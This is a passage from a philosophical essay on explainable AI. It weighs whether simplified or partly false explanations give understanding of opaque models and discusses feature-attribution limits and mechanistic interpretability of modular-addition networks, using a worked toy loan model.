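Boge thinks that this approach, which he calls the stakeholder perspective and illustrates with a quotation from Páez, leaves open why these people want to understand a model that already works. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a warbler migrating on a particular day is that the air has turned cold, while the ultimate causes include the lack of food in winter. In the same way, the proximate aim of XAI may always be to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, but its ultimate aim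 depends on where people use the model.

In medical practice, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to get patients to consent to the most reliable methods available, or to save lives. He cites a conference where a speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing them and a robot with a 2% chance, if nobody could say how the robot worked. All but one chose the human. In legal matters the ultimate aim is to establish who is responsible, as in April's case. In science it is to understand the world, not the model. So the ultimate aim varies with the context, not the individual.

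This offers the common standard that Páez lacks. Two doctors in the same hospital may need different presentations of a model, but we can judge both by whether patients do better. It also creates a problem for Páez, since in medicine and law understanding turns out to be a means, as explanation was. The standard doesn't settle every case, because April, the company that rejected her and a regulator share one context but want different things from an account of the ranking. In the medical case, if the purpose of XAI is to persuade patients to accept a reliable robot, a comforting but false story would do as well as a true account, and it would also persuade them to accept an unreliable robot. Boge does not recommend such stories, but only a requirement that the account be true, or close to true, rules them out.

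### From a slogan to a requirement

The phrase "understandable AI" was soon in wider use. *From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) to Understandable Artificial Intelligence (uAI)* (Abbass, Crockett et al., 2024), an editorial in an AI research journal published the same year as Páez's chapter, called explainable AI a trap because some researchers had come to treat it as an end rather than a means. Páez makes the same complaint. He also argues that explanation is impossible, but the complaint does not depend on that argument.

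Engineers have since tried to write understanding into the specifications of systems. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats understandability and explainability as two separate qualities that a system may have. A system is understandable if it can make a person understand its behaviour and reasoning, and explainable if it can provide information that helps a person understand them. A developer can therefore satisfy the definition of explainability by supplying helpful information, but can satisfy the definition of understandability only if somebody ends up understanding. Explanation remains a requirement here too, as a way to bring about understanding.

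Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make the most developed proposal in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. They ask why people should still want to understand the results of tasks that AI systems carry out and check more reliably than people could. They answer that understanding helps people decide what to pursue, act effectively, and govern themselves together, and that some people value it for its own sake. Páez measures understanding by successful use, so he has less to say about a mathematician who studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity.

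Their main practical idea is the understanding requirement, a written statement of who needs to understand what, why, how deeply, with what help, and how anyone will know. For the loan model, such a requirement might say:

- the clerks who answer applicants' questions must understand how decisions depend on income and debt;
- they need this to tell people what would change the result;
- they may use a one-page summary but not the model itself;
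- they must predict the decision correctly for 19 out of 20 new applicants, four of whom have gaps above 4;
- they must take the test again whenever the lender retrains the model.

A clerk who had learned the rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" would get 16 right and fail. The requirement deals with Ben's online form by stating which aids people may use. It addresses the worry about a common standard by setting one for each purpose in advance. It does not settle who chooses the purposes.

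Zhu and colleagues keep truth as a standard for explanations. They say that what counts as adequate understanding depends on the person and the purpose, but what is true does not, and an explanation that satisfies someone can still be false. One of their design patterns pairs a complex model with a simpler one that explains it, much as Páez recommends. They add that developers should state in advance how much the two models may disagree, include boundary cases in the comparison, and tell users where the simpler model is unreliable. They prefer a single model that people can follow directly if it would meet the same needs. They have worked through two hypothetical cases, an energy technology and a public investment, but have not yet measured whether their approach improves understanding.

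## The view that a simplified, partly false explanation can give understanding

Someone can agree with Páez that people come to understand opaque models through simpler ones and still call the simpler models explanations. On this middle position, the task of XAI is still to explain. An explanation is good if it gives its audience understanding, and some falsehood in it is tolerable. Defenders of this position have had to answer the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants people to stop explaining opaque models when the stakes are high.

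### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of an opaque one. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person who cannot tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

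Even a surrogate that closely imitates a model can have this problem, because it can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in her data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that people will be arrested because they are black, even though the model does not use race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica confused a surrogate's features with the model's when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions".

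Rudin recommends using a model that people can follow. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. Her advice seems sound where such a model exists. Developers working on images or translation often have no simple model that does as well, though Rudin hopes to build some interpretability into vision models too.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is weaker than it looks. The rule "approve gaps between 2 and 4" matches the loan model on every applicant, although the model works differently inside. Rudin would rightly tell the lender to use the rule instead of the model, but the rule is still a correct account of the model's decisions. It is also true that Ana would have got her loan with £10,000 more, although that sentence describes only a tiny part of the model. An explanation must be wrong only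 when it offers a simple model as a complete account of behaviour that no simple model can match.

### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher answered the objection in 2022 by granting most of it. He restates it as an argument with these premises:

- an explanation model does not compute the same function as the opaque model;
- it does not match the opaque model's outputs perfectly;
- an explanation with both of these defects probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding.

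Fleisher accepts that an explanation model can describe a different process from the one in the system it explains, and that its predictions can differ from the system's. He argues that it can still give understanding, because successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law describes a different process from the one in a real gas, and its predictions fail at high pressure, yet a student who learns it understands gases better. Elgin and Strevens would both agree, though they disagree about whether the false parts of a model contribute to the understanding.

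Fleisher then has to show that a method like LIME idealizes its target rather than merely getting it wrong. He checks whether such methods offer the benefits that idealizations offer in science. The most obvious is simplicity, since a person could work through LIME's weighted sum with pen and paper.

An obvious falsehood can also help by signaling that something does not matter, which philosophers call flagging. On Strevens's account, the assumption that the molecules of an ideal gas exert no forces on each other works this way. LIME treats the less influential parts of a photograph as if they had no influence, and greys them out. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that told wolves from huskies, they found that the classifier relied on the snow in the background. The other parts of the picture probably had some effect on the output, but ignoring them exposed the fault.

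Idealizations can also leave out things that do matter, to make one pattern clear. Vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model in which sharing is beneficial because others later share in return. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but including them would obscure the effect of reciprocity. LIME similarly leaves out the effects of drastic changes to the input, because applicants mostly want to know about changes they could make.

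Fleisher admits that a mistake can also make a model simpler. He treats these benefits as evidence of idealization, to weigh along with how well the explanation model predicts the opaque model's outputs. He also allows that successful uses of current methods may be rare. He claims only that imperfect fidelity is no objection in principle, and I think he establishes this. But flagging is harder to carry over from physics. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she recognizes that setting their interaction to zero is a fiction and sees its purpose, whereas an applicant told that only his income mattered has no reason to suspect a fiction.

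### A rule that is right 92% of the time

Setting h2 to zero in the loan model gives the surrogate rule "approve if the gap is at least 2", because the score then equals h1, which is at least 2 whenever the gap is. So the rule is to the loan model roughly as the ideal gas law is to a real gas. The real h2 is zero for gaps up to 3, and between 3 and 4 it lowers the score but never below 2, so it changes the decision only when the gap is above 4.

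Suppose 100 people apply:

| Gap | Applicants | Model's decision | Rule's answer | Cases in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 40 | refuse | refuse | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 52 | approve | approve | 52 |
| above 4 | 8 | refuse | approve | 0 |

fidelity = (40 + 52 + 0) ÷ 100 = 92%

The rule is wrong about all of the last 8 applicants. The model refuses all 8, so the rule is wrong about one in six of the model's 48 refusals. Refused applicants are also the most likely to ask for an explanation. Fidelity also depends on who applies. In a town where half the applicants had gaps above 4, the same rule would have a fidelity of 50% to the same model.

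How a person can use such a rule depends on whether they know where it fails. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare approximations of opaque models to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales. Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, they distinguish the respects in which a model is known to match its target, those in which it is known not to, and those that nobody has checked. For the loan rule, gaps up to 4 belong to the first group and gaps above 4 to the second, but someone who has only the rule cannot tell which gaps belong to which group. To that person an approximation is "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst misleading". Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that XAI researchers generally avoid testing their approximations and working out where they hold.

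This answers Rudin's point about the 10%, since a clerk who knows that the errors all lie above a gap of 4 can trust the rule completely for gaps up to 4. But it also weakens the claim that a falsehood gives the understanding. Once the clerk adds "for gaps up to 4" to the rule, her belief is no longer false, and the simplification helps her because she has a true belief about its limits.

Those limits can be hard to state for a weighted sum. Mittelstadt and colleagues take an example from Tim Miller, in which someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. He would still believe this if he learned that it had three wings, since it may have lost one. If it had two, he might think it was a fly, and he would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. One fixed weight for legs and another for wings cannot represent this reasoning. Researchers also have to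 choose what to compare an input with. If they compare a photograph with a plain grey image, its grey pixels seem to have no effect, and if they compare it with a blurred copy, its colours seem to have none. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that approximations suit experts testing a model, and that other people may do better with counterfactuals, which researchers can compute exactly.

### Good for whom, and for what

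A faithful explanation can be useless, and a helpful one can have little connection to what the model did. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for software that detects fake reviews, presents this as a dilemma and finds that explanations designed to be faithful predictably do badly at being helpful, and vice versa.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, respond by defining explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. On their account, a model is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for their purpose. They give the example of Mo, who understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. When a model is too complex for its audience, they recommend a partial, local or approximate account.

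Unlike Páez, they take the purposes from the people discussing the explanation, who may disagree about what the audience *ought* to be able to do. A lender, for example, cannot settle that disagreement by pointing out that its applicants seem content.

Nyrup and Robinson's main example is a model that needs no simplifying. It predicts whether patients will recover consciousness after a brain injury, using a weighted sum of nine features, and was right about 88% of the patients in a validation set. They judge it explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier findings, but not fully explainable to a doctor who must decide whether to use it in a hospital with different patients. Nobody knows enough about the brain processes behind the model's correlations to say whether those correlations would hold there. So even a perfectly faithful account of a model can be insufficient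 for some purposes.

Nyrup and Robinson also accept an awkward consequence of their view. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about what has happened. An account of the position of the stars would then count as a good explanation. But they say that people almost always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a coherent story is paternalistic and perhaps manipulative. They would rather argue this openly than rule out such explanations by definition.

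Their reply locates the objection correctly, but it treats truth as one purpose among others, to be dropped if people stop asking for it. James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Buijsman (2023) recommends to XAI researchers in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets a stricter minimum. Woodward requires an explanation to be at least approximately true, to imply the actual outcome, and to give the right answer for at least one case in which the outcome would have been different. The more such cases an explanation gets right, the better it is.

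By this standard, the loan rule explains Ana's refusal. It implies that a gap of 1 leads to a refusal, and correctly implies that a gap of 2 would have led to an approval. It still cannot explain Ben's. Whether it is true enough therefore varies with what somebody wants to do:

| Purpose | Is the rule true enough? |
|---|---|
| Telling an applicant with a gap below 2 why the model refused her | Yes |
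| Telling her how to get the loan | Yes, if she also learns not to go above 4 |
| Predicting decisions at a branch where no gap exceeds 4 | Yes |
| Forecasting how many of the 100 will get loans | Only roughly: the rule gives 60 and the model 52 |
| Telling Ben why the model refused him, or what to change | No |
| Checking the model for faults | No, because the rule omits the only fault |

The lender has no good reason to use this rule, since "approve gaps between 2 and 4" is just as easy to follow. A false simplification is worth accepting only when the accurate explanation is too complex for its users or nobody has found it. This is often true of large networks, and in those cases nobody can draw up a table like this one.

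### What separates an idealization from a deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, starts from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the country's health institute assumed in 2021 that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution and was later removed from the model. The ideal gas law also contains a deliberate falsehood, but it distorts something that makes no difference to the behaviour it explains. The nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to know.

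Sullivan does not think fidelity alone can detect this difference. She asks researchers to state the purpose of an explanation, say what kind of idealization serves it, test whether the explanation meets that standard, and check that users know what they are getting. She bases the test on Strevens's idea that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference, and suggests ways to apply it to models. One, which she calls "map", requires the explanation and the model to give the same output on every input. Another, "elimination", removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and requires the model's decision to stay the same. Researchers could relax either test by requiring it to hold only with some minimum probability.

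The loan rule fails the map requirement because of the 8 applicants, but it passes a version that requires 90% agreement. Sullivan suspects that even 80% agreement would be too low to show that an explanation identifies what drives a decision. In a comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85%, and LIME often did worse.

Elimination tests an explanation one case at a time. Setting h2, the hidden unit that the rule ignores, to zero leaves Ana's score at 1, so the model still refuses her and the rule passes. The same change makes the model approve Ben's loan, so the rule fails for him. Rudin's example also fails the test, because a surrogate that mentions only race treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and removing them would change the prediction. Fleisher's reply therefore does not protect that surrogate, whatever its fidelity. In practice, we cannot simply remove an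 applicant's income. We have to substitute another, and as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, it is unclear which. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tried elimination.

Counterfactual explanations are true of the model, but Sullivan thinks they can also deceive, because someone has to choose which of many possible changes to report. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of her race, but tells her that she would have got the loan with less debt. This may be sound advice, since she can pay off a debt and cannot change her race. But it conceals discrimination if the lender gives it as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan accepts such statements only if the lender presents them as advice.

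Good advice also has to be right about the world. If she had to work fewer paid hours to sell a house and pay off the debt, her income might fall too, and a method that changes one input at a time would miss this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that people easily mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world.

Sullivan's remaining check concerns the audience. The gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes, while most people who receive explanations of a model know little about machine learning. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) criticises researchers for choosing pictures that show a model attending to the same parts of an object as a person would, because this fits the method to human intuition, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) traces deceptive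 explanations to technical limits, people's biases and the priorities of organisations as well as to malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed in a user study that people trust explanations so readily that even output following XAI's own best practice can deceive them.

### Attributions and what-if questions

An explanation can also fail because somebody has designed the model to mislead the explanation method. Sullivan recounts that in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues got LIME and SHAP to hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, so a lender could use a model that refuses real applicants by postcode but judges the altered inputs by income. The explanation would then list income, and anyone who used it to work out what would have changed a real decision would get the wrong answer.

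Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that SHAP can fail at such questions even when nobody is trying to mislead. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the contribution it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a network's slopes between a baseline and the input.

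Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise the output. Let specificity be the chance that she correctly says yes when it would, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly says no when it would not, each taken for the model on which she does worst. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, both are 1/2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however she draws her conclusion from a complete and linear attribution,

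specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so she can be sure of doing no better than the coin. The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class, which ordinary neural networks satisfy.

The proof constructs models that behave in opposite ways near the case in question but receive the same attribution. The loan example can be adapted to show how. Treat the gap as the only input, compare Ben, whose gap is 5, with a reference applicant whose gap is 3, and suppose that a rival lender uses different scores:

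| Gap | 3 | 4 | 5 (Ben) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at Ben's lender | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score at the rival | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both lenders give Ben a score of 1 and the reference applicant a score of 3, so completeness requires the contribution of his gap to be 1 − 3 = −2 at both. With a pass mark of 2, the smallest change that gets Ben a loan is to lower his gap to 4 at his own lender but to raise it to 6 at the rival, so he cannot tell from the attribution whether to lower or raise it.

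A worst-case theorem does not rule out that attributions usually point the right way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. In a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing when used to predict whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain slopes could do better, but on images every method was close to guessing.

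People do draw such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose investigators concluded that eligibility criteria with SHAP-style values near zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Values near zero do not justify that conclusion. In the first section's calculation, Ben's debt had an attribution of 0, but £10,000 more debt would have got him the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times to answer that question.

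*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. It also shows that scores for whole groups of features can succeed in such cases.

This is a different problem from the one Rudin raised. SHAP's contributions do add up to the difference in output, so nothing in the attribution is false, but Ben cannot use it to work out what would get him a loan. The rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" is false, yet it gives 92 of the 100 applicants the right reason. If understanding a model means being able to answer what-if questions about it, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold, then whether an explanation is true does not settle how much understanding it gives. Fleisher's main example is also unaffected, because the theorem does not cover LIME, although LIME's results on images do not help his case.

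Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two models of the chemical bond that rest on incompatible assumptions. An attack that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so one method may reveal what another misses, though their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. No agreed rule exists for weighing the results against each other, and Sullivan expects that several explanations at once would confuse most non-engineers. Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, counts disagreement between methods among the biggest problems for XAI, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that explanations can differ even for the same data and model.

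Some of these disagreements are harmless once it is clear what each method measures. For Ben, SHAP gives his income −2 and his debt 0, while a weighted sum fitted close to his case gives income −1 and debt +1 for each £10,000. Both are correct, although they seem to contradict each other about whether debt matters. SHAP divides up the difference between Ben's score and the reference applicant's. The weighted sum describes how small changes would affect his score, so it is the only one of the two that would help him get the loan.

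## Whether one can understand a model without explaining any single output

SHAP and the weighted sum both describe one decision, to refuse Ben a loan. Someone might try to understand the loan model itself by collecting explanations of decisions like this one, or without explaining any decisions. Whether either approach can work depends on what there is to understand about a model.

### The function, the computation and the training

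A model has learned a function, which assigns an output to each input. The rule "approve gaps from 2 to 4" completely describes the function for the loan model's decisions. The model also has a computation that carries out the function, here through the hidden units h1 and h2. Finally, it has a training history, which set its weights. Training involves the data, the network's design, a learning rule, and an objective, which is the quantity the learning rule is meant to improve.

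Suppose the lender fitted the loan model's weights to its own past loans, and only six of those borrowers had gaps above 4, five of whom defaulted. The model could easily learn to refuse such people. Someone who knows about the six borrowers understands why the model has an upper limit, which they could not learn from the rule or the formulas.

| What a person understands | What they can say about the loan model | What they may still not know |
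|---|---|---|
| The function | It approves gaps from 2 to 4 | That h2 exists |
| The computation | h2 lowers the score once the gap passes 3 | Why h2 has the weight it has |
| The training | A few odd records taught it to refuse large gaps | Where the refusals begin |

Beisbart and Räz describe a similar scheme by Carlos Zednik, who borrows the levels that David Marr used to study vision. People who build a model mostly ask how it turns inputs into outputs, so they need to know its algorithm and how the machine implements it. People subject to a decision mostly ask why, and Zednik thinks they can find the answer in what the model computes. His scheme has no separate place for training, although Beisbart and Räz note that training also involves too many calculations for anyone to follow.

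Knowing which function a network computes doesn't tell you how it computes it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned to track whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an odd or an even number of 1s. All 30 were right every time. To find the smallest group of hidden units that carried the running answer, the researchers copied a group's activity from one input into the network's run on another and checked whether the output changed to match. Reaching a success rate above 90% took two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

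### Explaining an output without understanding the model

Ana's gap is 1, and the lender tells her to widen it by 1. The advice is correct, because a gap of 2 gives a score of 2 and she gets the loan. But if she concludes that a wider gap is always better and saves until hers is 5, her score is 1 again and she doesn't get the loan. If she passes the advice on to Ben and he follows it, his gap goes from 5 to 6 and his score falls from 1 to 0.

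A full trace of her refusal has the same weakness. It is accurate and complete, but because h2 is 0 for her, she would have got the same score whether the model subtracted h2 twice, added it twice or multiplied it by a hundred. Traces of every applicant with a gap of 3 or less wouldn't show how the model uses h2 either. Likewise, someone who spent 57 years following one mammogram through the breast-tissue classifier would know how it reached that output, but might have no idea what it would do with the next one.

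It is less clear whether a person with such a trace understands even the one output. Páez, following Stephen Grimm, argues that understanding a decision always takes some understanding of the model. In his example of global warming, nobody can answer the what-if questions without a basic grasp of the atmosphere's structure and behavior. That grasp is objectual understanding of a larger subject. Grimm and Páez conclude that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale, not a separate kind.

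The stricter demand for truth in understanding-why seemed to distinguish the two. Páez replies that this demand is convincing only in simple cases such as the house fire, where someone can list all the relevant causes, and is doubtful when an investigator has to rely on an idealized theory.

The first half of this argument is persuasive, because nobody can say what would have happened to Ana at a gap of 2 without knowing how the score varies around her case. The step from there to "the same kind of understanding" is weaker, because one thing can require another without being an instance of it, as filling in a tax return requires some arithmetic but is not a branch of arithmetic.

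If Páez is right, though, an explanation of one output must convey part of the model to give any understanding. Someone who understood the whole computation would also understand every decision, so a thorough understanding could not leave the outputs unexplained. A partial understanding could still miss the part that matters in a given case. For example, a clerk who knows all about h1 and nothing about h2 understands some of the model but cannot explain Ben's refusal.

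Páez also denies that advice like Ana's is an explanation, because it is a hypothetical statement about what would have got her the loan, while explaining why the model refused her rather than approved her requires facts about what happened. By Woodward's standard, the advice does explain a little, and it would explain more if the lender added how far it holds.

### The view that understanding a model may need no explanation

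Beisbart and Räz separate the two kinds of understanding that Grimm and Páez join. They say that understanding why requires explanatory information, but that objectual understanding of a domain may not require any explanation. Victor Gijsbers, whom they cite, has argued that classification can add to understanding. Sorting animals into species shows how living things are related without explaining why any animal is as it is.

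They suggest that interpretability is best understood as objectual understanding of a model, because someone with this understanding can answer several kinds of questions, only some of which ask for explanations. They also think that Erasmus and colleagues misdescribe interpretation, because researchers who try to interpret a network don't usually have an explanation to start from. These researchers want to understand an algorithm, a model and its behaviour. Erasmus and colleagues could say that the weights supply the missing explanation, but few researchers think of their work as translating an explanation.

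The separation also gives Beisbart and Räz a way out of a dilemma. Explanations of deep networks seem to be either too complicated to use or false. They propose to keep requiring that explanations be true and to wait until someone finds a true account of how these networks work. In the meantime, people can gain a moderate understanding from simplified models, and as Kvanvig pointed out, they need not believe the false parts of those models. Beisbart and Räz admit that this proposal fails if understanding is basically knowledge of an explanation, as Khalifa holds.

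So they answer this section's question with a cautious yes. However, they show only that the possibility is open, and do not describe a network that somebody understands without being able to explain anything about it. To find out whether such networks exist, one has to look at what researchers know about actual networks.

### Understanding how a network came about

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But nobody can explain in the same way how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, the best way to understand a network is through its architecture, objective and learning rule.

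The argument depends on compressibility, or how short a description can be and still work. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go. It has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and a hint that rules out half of them lowers the exponent, 10⁴⁸, by only about 0.3. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would improve play.

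Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no one could work this out from a principle. A network has to learn such facts from its data, and a description short enough to grasp would leave most of them out. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not interpret even the compressed versions.

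They describe a real kind of understanding. Someone who has it can build another network, work out why training has stalled, and adapt the design to a new task. The weights alone would not help with any of these. But this understanding does not explain any single output. For example, knowing that the lender fitted a network with two hidden units to its past loans would not tell anyone what the model will output for Ben.

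But someone can understand a model's code without understanding why it works. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in standard image collections and trained networks on them. The networks still learned the shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising them. With the correct labels, the same kind of network does well on images it has never seen. Existing theories of learning could not explain the difference, and in a 2021 update the researchers wrote that a full mathematical explanation was still a challenge.

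Beisbart and Räz mention one attempt to explain why neural networks generalize, by Naftali Tishby and others, who propose that a well-trained network balances predicting accurately against keeping a compressed representation of its inputs. Räz has argued that this closely resembles a statistical explanation in Salmon's sense. If the account succeeds, it will explain why networks do well on new cases in general, but not why one of them classified a particular photograph as a dog. So one can understand something important about a model without explaining any single output, though this understanding does involve explaining a fact about the model as a whole.

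### A network with one explanation for every output

Lillicrap and Kording allowed that somebody might one day find a compact description of a trained network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found one for a network that does clock arithmetic, the task on which Freeborn based his argument. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers on a clock that returns to 0 at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training.

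An ordinary clock face shows how it gets the answer. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Added together they make 450 degrees, which is once round the clock and 90 degrees more, where the 3 is. The network places its numbers round a circle in the same way and adds the angles with standard identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

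It then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, and the right answer would beat the next one by 1 to 0.998. The network avoids this by using five circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. Moving from one number to the next means moving 14 places round one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. For the sum a + b, the score of a candidate c is roughly

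score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the weight of each circle. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this in several ways. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network much worse. When they kept only the five circles, its error fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single circle.

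For this network, understanding the model and explaining its outputs go together, as one would expect from Páez's view. The explanation of why it answered 7 to 100 + 20 is the general account with those two numbers filled in, and the same account explains the other 12,768 sums. The researchers started from regular waves in the network's weights and activity rather than from single answers, and the explanations of those answers followed.

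Nanda and colleagues could also explain much of the training. The circles formed gradually, while the network's accuracy on unseen sums was still low. The sudden improvement that Freeborn describes, known as grokking, came only later, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would happen.

Single training runs are as hard to explain as single outputs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), researchers slightly changed the rounding in training runs by switching the device or the order in which it added numbers. Some runs that had generalised no longer did, and some that had failed now succeeded, but the share that generalised did not detectably change. A researcher could understand this training well enough to estimate how often runs generalise and still be unable to say why one run failed.

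### Whether similar networks learn the same algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that the account of this network often does not apply to others like it. The paper compared a standard transformer with a variant in which attention, the mechanism that decides how much each input counts, is held constant. Both learned to add on a circle of 59 numbers. The standard one appeared to add angles, as on a clock, while the variant appeared to use a different method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

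The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling that gives 450 degrees, which is 3 o'clock again. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the clock, although their totals are 8 and 10.

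Zhong and colleagues found traces of this weakness in the variant. Its scores depended on how far apart the two numbers were, and the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for only 33% of sums. Three circles together were right for 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

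If they are right, two networks can give the same answer to every sum and still need different explanations for each answer. A person who understood one network could not assume that the other worked the same way. Each network would need its own investigation, which would make it harder to understand networks in general.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenged this result in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that clock and pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the same way, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. They compare the shared algorithm to a standard method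 for searching a network of roads, which programmers can write with different data structures without changing the method.

The abstract account gives predictions that no explanation of a single sum would. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the clock. By their formula, for a clock with 113 numbers, six randomly chosen circles are enough 90% of the time for the right answer to beat every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied has five circles.

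Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the two algorithms do not differ even at a lower level. They examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, analyzing all the units belonging to one circle together instead of one by one. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc. The dependence on the distance between the numbers, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza algorithm, appeared in the clock network too. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

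This evidence is strong for the networks studied, and it also changes the earlier explanation. That explanation had passed careful tests, and nobody disputes the circles or the final scores, but the account of how the units combine the two numbers has been revised. Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how much detail one includes. Someone can understand the abstract method, and therefore why the answers come out right, without being able to trace a single sum through the units.

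Networks that multiply on a clock were a related puzzle, because they seemed to use all possible circles at once in no readable pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of mathematical tool. An analysis using waves suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. With a clock of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. The network had a short description that the earlier analysis missed. This is a reason to hesitate before concluding, as Lillicrap and Kording do, that a network has no compact description, although arithmetic is an unusually tidy subject.

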